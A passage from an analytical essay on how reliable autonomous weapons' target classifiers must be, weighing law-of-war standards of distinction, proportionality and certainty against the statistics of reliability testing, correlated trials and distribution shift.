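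### What the law of war requires

Using a machine that outperforms soldiers may still violate international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which regulates how armies fight. Many of its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts much of it as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 51's rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, including doing everything feasible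 to verify the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but neither it nor the other articles give a probability.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon usually doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore concludes that this person must ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Taken literally, this would rule out any weapon with an error rate above zero. But the ICRC also asks users to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which is a more workable standard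 because every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing.

Distinction is easier to test for some targets than for others. Lawyers call a missile launcher a military objective "by nature", and it remains one wherever it goes. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only by use. Once the army has returned it, the lorry is civilian again, though it looks the same to a camera. A classifier could recognise that lorry perfectly and still cause an unlawful attack. For this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

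Proportionality is harder still to test. A launcher detector estimates whether an object is a launcher, not how many people are in the house next door or whether destroying this launcher matters much today. A policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), warns that targeting software pushes human judgement out of such assessments by relying on quantification. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes similar pressure on the law's other indeterminate terms. The warning is fair, although numbers do help with some parts of the assessment. An army would be negligent not to estimate how many people a blast will probably injure, but it can't run a test to find out how many injuries are "excessive".

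Under Article 57, an attacker may have to use a safer method of attack if one is feasible, even if the machine alone would outperform a soldier alone. Suppose the crews from the earlier example check every vehicle that the detector marks, and that their errors are independent of the detector's. A false alarm then remains only if both make the same mistake, so the false alarm rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.02 per cent, but the share of launchers found also falls, from 95 to about 86 per cent. Where launchers are 1 per cent of the traffic, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 49 to 98 per cent. Real crews will do less well, because they may defer to the detector or be misled by the same images. But if there is time to gain even half of the benefit, it is hard to see how a commander who skips the check has done everything feasible.

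Verification also involves more than looking at one image. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of a system such as Lavender into three stages. Legal qualification is deciding what kind of person may be attacked, classification is deciding whether this individual is of that kind, and identification or location is deciding where the individual is. A false alarm can arise at each stage. If each stage were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 86 per cent of the time. However, people can also add checks at these stages. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) similarly argues that selection by autonomous weapons is never fully automated, because people narrow the pool of possible targets before the weapon does anything.

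Article 36 weapons reviews legally require some evidence of reliability. The ICRC holds that a reviewer must be able to anticipate how a weapon will behave in its normal or expected use, and that a state must review it again if machine learning changes how it selects targets. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* also treats rigorous testing before deployment as a moral duty, because an untested weapon increases the risk of killing innocent people and even of starting a war by accident. It recommends comparing a weapon with the available alternatives, including a human, and introducing it gradually, as hospitals do with junior doctors. It also asks testers to provide what Roff and Danks call values-based trust. However, it describes assurance that the weapon will predictably behave as the law requires, which is valuable but is still trust based on predictability.

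### How sure an attacker must be

Lawyers have long argued about how much doubt Article 50 allows. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) shows that the diplomats who drafted the protocol in the 1970s debated the question and left it open. A strict reading would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, but states have never fought that way. Under Britain's military manual, the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. American forces speak of "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, but as a matter of policy, not law.

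The wording of the standard may matter less than the circumstances. According to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, the law itself sets a sliding scale. A headquarters with good intelligence, weeks to decide and several chances to strike may have to be close to certain, while a patrol under fire can act with much less certainty.

This scale makes it hard to compare machines with frightened soldiers, because the law tolerates more doubt from those soldiers when they are in danger and short of time. A drone with nobody aboard can often wait, and the British exception for protecting troops has little force when only the drone is at risk. The first advantage of robots on Arkin's list, that they do not need to protect themselves, is therefore also a reason to hold them to a higher standard than the soldier.

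Several scholars have proposed how certain an attacker should be before using force. Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss describe, borrows a set of increasingly strict standards from American law on police searches. "Reasonable suspicion" would be enough to attack people and equipment presumed to belong to the enemy, such as tanks in a conventional war. Attacking an object that normally has a civilian use would require "probable cause", and attacking a civilian suspected of taking part in the fighting would require a "preponderance" of the evidence, meaning that the suspicion is more likely than not to be correct. Far from any battlefield, Corn would require something like "clear and convincing" proof.

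Schmitt and Schauss prefer to weigh the value of the attack against the risk of a mistake. In slightly simplified notation, they would allow an attack if

*G* × *p* × *k* × *n* > *H* × (1 − *p*) × *k*

*G* is the value of the effect that the attacker wants, and *H* is the harm done if the target turns out to be civilian. The probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly is *p*, and *k* is the probability that the strike destroys what it hits. The last term, *n*, reflects how far the destruction would bring about the desired effect, since killing a commander achieves little if a deputy takes over the next day. When *k* is the same on both sides it cancels, and the condition becomes

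*p* > *H* / (*H* + *nG*)

If a mistake would be as bad as a success would be good, the attacker must be more than 50 per cent sure. If a mistake would be 20 times as bad, the figure is about 95 per cent. But if the target is valuable enough that success would count for four times as much as a mistake, the figure falls to 20 per cent, so the formula allows an attack on someone who is probably a civilian.

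Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, had already made this objection to balancing in general. Haque argues that balancing ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die, and proposes that a soldier may never attack without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however valuable the target. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies with the consequences of error. Schmitt and Schauss reply that this relies on ideas from outside the law. They also insist that nobody should apply their formula mechanically, and they accept that speculation alone can never justify an attack. Haque's argument is stronger, because it is hard to see what the presumption in Article 50 is for if a person who is 80 per cent likely to be a civilian is not a case of doubt.

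In a later book, Haque splits reasonable belief into two conditions. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and it must be weighty enough to support any belief at all. The second condition is useful for judging classifiers because a score of 0.97 seems to satisfy the first but may deserve no weight if the image is unlike anything in the training data. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) proposes replacing Haque's minimum standard with preponderance of the evidence, partly because a test that relies on the attacker's beliefs creates problems of its own. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* describes a stricter suggestion for the American manual, which was to presume that a person is a civilian whenever the officer is "not fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target.

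Preponderance is the only one of these standards that translates directly into a number, more than 50 per cent. Where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, 91 per cent of the detector's marks are right, which easily meets the standard. Where one in 100 is a launcher, 49 per cent are right, so a mark on its own falls just short. The human crews do worse, at 83 and 31 per cent. In the second area, the detector is therefore better than the crews but still does not meet the standard. A commander there would need further evidence about the particular vehicle, whether the detector or a crew had marked it.

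The law governing police is stricter than the law of war. In war, a soldier may attack a sleeping enemy soldier because the target belongs to the enemy's forces. The United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of firearms generally allow officers to use guns against people only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few closely related cases. They allow intentionally lethal shooting only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. In American law, reasonable suspicion lets an officer briefly stop someone in the street, but under Corn's ladder an equivalent level of evidence would justify attacking a tank and its crew.

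Even a gun detector that never makes a mistake therefore cannot give the police the evidence they need to justify force. A correct alert establishes that someone has a gun, but not that the person is about to shoot, and in many American towns the person may be carrying it legally. A school or police force choosing a standard for such a detector should ask whether an alert justifies sending someone to look. The officer who arrives should decide whether to draw a weapon, based on evidence the detector doesn't provide.

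### Limits from bombs and aircraft

A fixed number would avoid many of these arguments, and weapons makers already work to some numerical limits. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline and let commanders keep using older stocks until it had replacements. The limit covers small bombs that arm but fail to explode, because these go on killing people after the battle. It doesn't cover bombs that explode in the wrong place. A 1 per cent failure rate can also still leave many duds. A full load of twelve M26 rockets carries 7,728 submunitions, so about 77 would remain unexploded on the ground.

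Anyone who applies the figure to a target classifier must decide what it is a percentage of. The launcher detector wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, which just meets the limit, but 9 per cent of its marks are wrong in one area and 51 per cent in the other. The states that joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions avoided such problems by writing design rules, which an inspector can check without calculating a rate. The ICRC notes that a weapon escapes the ban only if, among other things, it has fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single object and equipped with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

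American nuclear weapons have a much stricter limit. Criteria dating from 1968 limit the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, before the weapon has received its arming signals, to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. Designers put several barriers between an accident and a detonation, and infer the overall risk from the barriers' failure rates rather than by observing a billion weapons over their lifetimes. If three barriers each fail once in 1,000 times, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times.

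This reasoning applies to part of an autonomous weapon, since engineers can build independent barriers that stop a munition from arming before launch. But it doesn't apply to the classifier, which typically fails by giving a wrong answer while all its parts are working. Adding two more classifiers would help only if they made different mistakes, and networks trained on similar images tend to make the same ones.

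The aviation figure is one in a billion per flight hour for any single failure in an airliner's systems that would be catastrophic. Regulators derived it from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. At 50 civilian vehicles an hour, the launcher detector makes one false alarm every two hours, which is 500 million times the aviation figure.

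Aviation regulators don't apply the figure to software errors, so that comparison is less damning than it looks. They accept that nobody can estimate such small probabilities for a program, and they require a disciplined development process instead. To set the figure, they began with the harm that the public already tolerated, set a limit for the whole aircraft, and gave each part a share. An army could use the same method to set a limit on wrongful strikes in a campaign and work out how many each classifier may contribute. The ICRC (2019) draws a different lesson from the safety standards for civilian autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars, which also require human supervision, a way to switch the machine off, and limits on where it operates.

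The US military already uses a threshold for acceptable civilian harm, called the "non-combatant casualty value". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) borrows it to study language models in simulated targeting. The threshold applies to people near a legitimate target, and sets no limit on how often the target itself may turn out to be a civilian.

### Objections that a better machine would not answer

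Some critics would accept no level of reliability as sufficient. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that must not be crossed, as Global Issues reported in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on more than a decade of work on the consequences of removing "meaningful human control" from the use of force. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. It expects many weapons that use machine learning to fall into the second group.

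Much of this case is about unreliability. The ICRC doubts, for instance, that a weapon could distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help, and the law protects them all. These are serious problems, but testers could film such scenes and count the weapon's errors. If it made few enough errors across a wide enough range of scenes, this objection would no longer be convincing.

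Commanders lawfully fire artillery even though where the shells fall is a matter of probability. The ICRC nonetheless finds it hard to accept that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm if the only available predictions are probability distributions. Gunners, however, know their distribution well, including roughly where the worst shell will land, whereas a classifier that nobody has tested among haystacks may mark every haystack as a target. Better testing and limits on the area of use would reduce this problem. An explanation of how the classifier works is valuable mainly because it helps predict the classifier's behaviour in untested conditions.

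Other legal objections are harder to answer. One of the ICRC's examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell the weapons remains protected, but one who wants to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. The ICRC argues that such judgements cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile. A defender of machines can answer that humans find these cases hard too, and that a machine could be scored against the right answers if experts agreed on them. But where experts cannot agree, there is no basis for calling the machine reliable. The ICRC also reads the law as addressed to people, which would mean that commanders must judge the lawfulness of an attack themselves, however accurate the machine is.

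The moral objections depend even less on error rates. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* groups them under loss of human agency, loss of human dignity and erosion of moral responsibility. The argument from dignity is that a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a profile, without anyone having considered whether that person should live. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, made this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. It applies even to an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully shoot, so a perfect classifier would not remove the objection.

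An obvious reply to the dignity argument is that soldiers already kill people without considering them individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each person in it, and a landmine goes off without anyone considering the victim. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the ICRC attributes that ban to their indiscriminate effects, which is a concern about reliability. A harder challenge, from Arkin's side, is that if a machine would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it for the sake of dignity means accepting more deaths. Someone who takes the dignity argument seriously has to say that the manner of a killing can matter enough to justify those deaths. That position is coherent, and no test could settle it, but it requires accepting more avoidable deaths as machines improve.

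In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that nobody should use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for deaths. *Warfare* replies that existing weapons are still tools, and that whoever switched one on is a better candidate for blame than the tool. It concedes that blaming that person may be unfair if the weapon acts unpredictably.

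Better evidence closes much of the responsibility gap for machines with narrow tasks and known error rates. A commander who has been told that a weapon will wrongly strike one vehicle in 100, and who uses it anyway, can fairly be held to account for that choice. The remaining objection is that nobody decided to kill this particular person, which is the dignity argument again.

### One munition, several verdicts

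Suppose a circling munition strikes every vehicle that the launcher detector marks. The table shows how it would be judged in two areas, using the error rates from the earlier examples. The legal rows cover only whether the vehicle is a launcher, not proportionality. In the rows on balancing, a correct strike achieves its full military effect.

| Standard | One vehicle in 10 is a launcher (91% of strikes right) | One vehicle in 100 is a launcher (49% of strikes right) |
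|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors of both kinds than trained crews | Accept | Accept |
| Target more likely than not to be lawful | Accept | Reject |
| Balancing, if a wrong strike counts half as much as a right one (needs 33%) | Accept | Accept |
| Balancing, if a wrong strike counts 20 times as much (needs 95%) | Reject | Reject |
| Feasible precautions, if crews have time to check each mark | Reject without the check | Reject without the check |
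| At most 1% of civilian vehicles wrongly marked | Accept | Accept |
| At most 1% of strikes wrong | Reject | Reject |
| One wrong strike per billion hours | Reject | Reject |
| ICRC's proposed treaty rules | Reject, because civilian vehicles are present | Reject, because civilian vehicles are present |
| Argument from dignity | No objection to vehicles as targets; reject at any error rate if the targets are people | No objection to vehicles as targets; reject at any error rate if the targets are people |

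## Calculating how much testing a claim needs

The verdicts on the circling munition treated the launcher detector's error rates as known. But testers see only how many vehicles the detector got right and wrong, and must work out which error rates could plausibly have produced that result.

### Trials without an error

Suppose the maker claims that the detector wrongly marks at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and it marks none of the 100 that testers show it. This is weak support for the claim, because a detector that wrongly marked 2 per cent would still have a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of marking none of them.

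Let *p* be the error rate that testers want to rule out, and *n* the number of independent trials. A detector with an error rate of *p* or worse gets through all *n* trials without an error with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers choose a small number *a* and run enough trials to bring this probability down to *a*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

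*n* ≥ ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Setting *a* to 0.05 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate of 1 per cent, *n* must then be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = −2.996/−0.01005 = 298.1, so 299 trials are needed.

| Error rate to rule out | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 690,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

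At 95 per cent confidence the answer is always close to 3 divided by *p*. The answer also depends on the confidence level, which varies by industry. Carmakers sometimes settle for 50 per cent when they test components, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence, in this kind of calculation, means a detector that breaks the limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95 per cent probability that the detector meets the limit. That probability would also depend on what people knew about the detector before the test.

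The maker's other claim, that the detector finds at least 95 per cent of launchers, needs its own trials. To rule out a miss rate of 5 per cent, testers need to see the detector find 59 launchers in a row. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, they would have to watch about 5,900 vehicles to see that many launchers, so they will usually have to stage them. If they want separate results for each of the 120 combinations of terrain, weather, range and training described earlier, they need nearly 36,000 civilian vehicles.

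A test that allows no errors is also hard on good detectors. One that wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 trials only 22 per cent of the time. Testers can be more lenient if they run more trials. To allow one error, they add the probability of exactly one error to the probability of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ *a*

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials if no errors are allowed, 473 if one is allowed and 628 if two are allowed. The longer tests are less likely to fail a good detector. A detector with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent passes the 299-trial test 74 per cent of the time and the 473-trial test 92 per cent of the time.

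Testers have to fix the number of permitted errors in advance. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one error, and only then decide to continue to 473. A detector with a 1 per cent error rate now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. More extensions would raise it further.

Errors accumulate even at very low rates. If each decision has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance of no error in 1,000 decisions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran, 1,000 decisions take three days. Over all 13,000 targets, that error rate would mean 13 wrong decisions on average, and the chance of making no wrong decisions would be about two in a million.

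### Why video frames are not separate trials

The formulas assume that trials are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in the next more likely. Video breaks this assumption. When a drone flies past a lorry and records 20 frames, the lorry, the light and the angle barely change between them, so a detector that wrongly marks the lorry in one frame will probably do so in others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that the inputs on which a program fails often lie close together, and that a system that enters such a region tends to stay there for a while. A driverless car, for example, might make a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions.

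Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which correlation raises the number of observations needed:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of frames in each pass and *r* is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. With 20 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 299 independent trials therefore become about 3,140 frames, from 157 passes. (Statisticians devised the formula for averages. For a run without errors it is a rule of thumb, and in this example a slightly cautious one.)

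A maker who filmed 15 passes and counted the 300 frames as 300 trials would have the equivalent of about 29 independent trials, enough to rule out an error rate of 10 per cent but not 1 per cent. The testers would need to film more lorries. Filming each one for longer would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.5 even an endless pass is equivalent to no more than two independent trials.

They also need a value for *r*, which they can only estimate from errors, so a test without errors cannot provide one. The safe course is to count each pass as a single trial and collect 299 passes. Even these passes are not fully independent if they all show the same three lorries on the same afternoon.

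Salako and Zhao also find that a perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A plausible reason is that a few isolated failures suggest that the system's failures don't come in clusters. A perfect record could also come from a system that hasn't yet met the conditions in which it fails repeatedly.

### Rates too small to test

If the detector encounters 50 civilian vehicles an hour, filming 299 of them will take about six hours and filming 2,995 will take about 60. Three million would take nearly seven years of continuous filming. Testing for the failure rates that regulators require of aircraft would take far too long to be practical.

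In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate. Running the software faster than real time seldom solves the problem, because somebody also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

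Butler and Finelli also considered combining several less reliable programs. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two of them fail together, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. But nobody can assume that the programs fail independently, and proving it requires measuring how often they fail together, a rate too low to measure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

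Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a system should expect after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and showing that a system has an even chance of working for another billion hours requires first watching it work for a billion.

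Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves, since the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault.

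*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

An ordinary test programme can still show whether a target classifier's error rate is as low as one in 100, or one in 1,000, and the standards that a classifier might realistically meet lie in that range. Littlewood and Strigini remark that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology while protection from the system's own faults calls for simple designs. But testing alone cannot support a maker's claim that a weapon will strike wrongly only once in a billion hours.

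### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the 299-trial formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

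That is the most favourable case. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the cars are 20 per cent better than people takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same comparison takes 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving them before putting them on sale.

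Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has nearly reached the first of those distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, roughly 180 instead of 1,020. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 per cent less frequent.

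Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an outside study supports them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute of American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

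Both comparisons use the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or half asleep, and an alert driver would be harder to beat. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the insurers' study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's own analysis leaves out freeways, includes no city with much snow, and pools many versions of the software, so it does not give the crash rate of the version now on the road. But an 82 per cent reduction is too large for these objections to explain away easily.

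Waymo's record is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic. The company still says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Waymo could show a difference in injuries because injuries are much more common and the improvement was far larger than 20 per cent. It accumulated these miles while carrying passengers, after it had decided on other grounds that the cars were ready. A record like this can confirm a decision to field a system, but it can't be the basis for that decision because it is collected afterward.

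### Why weapons seldom earn such a record

Many weapons are used too rarely for their use to provide reliability figures. A ship's missile defence may never fire at a real missile, and a loitering munition is destroyed the first time it works. But decision-support software may examine thousands of vehicles a day, so lack of use is a poor excuse for having no reliability figures on a system like Maven.

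Finding out whether the detector was right is a harder problem. A car crash leaves dents and police reports, and American law requires Waymo to report it. After a strike on a lorry, there may be only a burnt wreck in territory the attacker does not control, and the people best placed to say what the lorry carried may be dead. Misses are even harder to discover, because a launcher the detector overlooked does not appear in any log. If analysts judge a strike from the image that led to it, they are likely to repeat any mistake the detector made and count the strike as a success.

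Outsiders cannot calculate a system's error rate if its operator keeps secret how much the system has been used. The insurers' researchers had crash reports from several driverless car companies but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others did not disclose how far their cars had driven. With weapons, outsiders may learn of some wrongful strikes from journalists and survivors, but they rarely learn how many decisions the system made. An army may know both the number of wrongful strikes and the number of decisions, and it could show them to an outside body with security clearance without publishing them.

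Unlike a pedestrian, an enemy also adapts to the system. Once launcher crews start using new netting, the miss rate measured last spring may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and this adaptation makes that much harder to achieve in war than on the road.

An army can still build part of a record without firing a weapon. It can run the detector on surveillance footage and have analysts identify a random sample of the vehicles, using better images or reports from people on the ground. The sample should include vehicles the detector did not mark, because otherwise the analysts won't find the ones it missed. If the sample contained 2,995 independently chosen civilian vehicles and the detector raised no false alarms on them, the army could support a claim that the false alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent for that area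 and season.

### Counting earlier evidence

The 299-trial formula leaves out what engineers knew about the detector before the test. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes this knowledge into account. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for every possible error rate, and nobody can justify that many numbers. The conservative version needs little more than the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the claim.

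Call the goal *g* and the confidence *q*. Infinitely many sets of beliefs are consistent with these two numbers, and the method uses whichever one leads to the lowest confidence after the test. If the test produces no errors, the worst case is simple. It gives a probability of *q* that the error rate is exactly *g*, and a probability of 1 − *q* that the rate is just above *p*, the limit in the claim. Bayes' theorem then gives

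confidence after *n* trials without error = *q*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / (*q*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Suppose the launcher detector's engineers aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that they achieved it. The claim to be tested is still 1 per cent. After 83 trials without an error, the top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.999⁸³, or 0.828. The other term in the denominator is 0.1 × 0.99⁸³, or 0.043. The result is 0.828 / 0.871, just over 95 per cent, so 83 trials are enough where the earlier formula required 299. (The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, but people who make decisions tend to use them in the same way.)

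The reduction in testing is similar for cars. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 90 per cent prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, it takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

The result depends heavily on *q*. If the evidence for the detector justified only 50 per cent confidence, 83 trials without an error would raise it to 68 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 326 such trials, more than if the assessor had left out the earlier evidence. A high *q* is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. For someone who began with no opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A maker would therefore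 need eight successes out of eight to justify 90 per cent, and the earlier products would have to be very similar to the new one.

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could also come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car without using machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by established methods. A classifier on its own has nothing comparable, and high scores on images from the training range give little reason to trust it on a different front. Even slight doubts about a change add a lot of testing. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a car is no less safe in a second city, or after an update, the car must drive another 19 million miles on top of the 69 million already driven. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it must drive another 170 million.

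The method also requires much more testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that requires 5 billion under the RAND formula. The worked case still assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor doubts this assumption and starts with too little confidence in the system, a long run without failures eventually lowers that confidence, which makes testing futile.

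One of the method's developers, writing on a safety engineers' mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove even with it. The method can save a good deal of testing for the more modest claims made about classifiers, if the assessor records *q* and the evidence for it before the first trial. The order matters because an assessor who settles on 90 per cent after seeing 83 successful trials has counted those trials twice.

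## Testing in conditions unlike the training data

If a launcher detector makes no errors in 299 trials, testers can claim that it wrongly marks at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, but only where the vehicles, scenery and weather resemble those in the trials. Conditions in a war may well be different. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it processes in use.

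Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a report in which a United Nations research institute warns that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build and verify a system. The article also recalls a 2020 video presentation in which a sensor company executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

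### What can change between the test and the war

The most familiar kind of shift is new scenery or weather. Snow changes nearly every pixel around a launcher, but the correct label is still "launcher". The distribution of the images, *x*, changes, while the probability of each label given the image, *P*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Even a small change in the image can matter. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt an algorithm's tracking of a vessel. Manson wrote a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced Maven Smart System.

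The mix of objects can also change while each object looks the same. Suppose the launcher detector wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of cars and 10 per cent of timber lorries as launchers. Where timber lorries make up 5 per cent of civilian traffic and cars the rest, it wrongly marks about 1 per cent of civilian vehicles (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10). In a logging district where timber lorries make up 40 per cent, it wrongly marks 4.3 per cent, even if launchers make up the same share of all traffic in both districts.

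The correct label for an image can change even when the image does not. Suppose an army leaves a barracks and the town turns it into a school. From above, the roof may look exactly as it did. A classifier trained on the old labels will still label the building a barracks, and a test that uses those labels will count the answer as correct. The school that an American missile hit in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. Testing on more images with old labels would not expose this error. Testers need recent labels from a source that the system does not use, such as people who know the town.

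### Averages and reweighting

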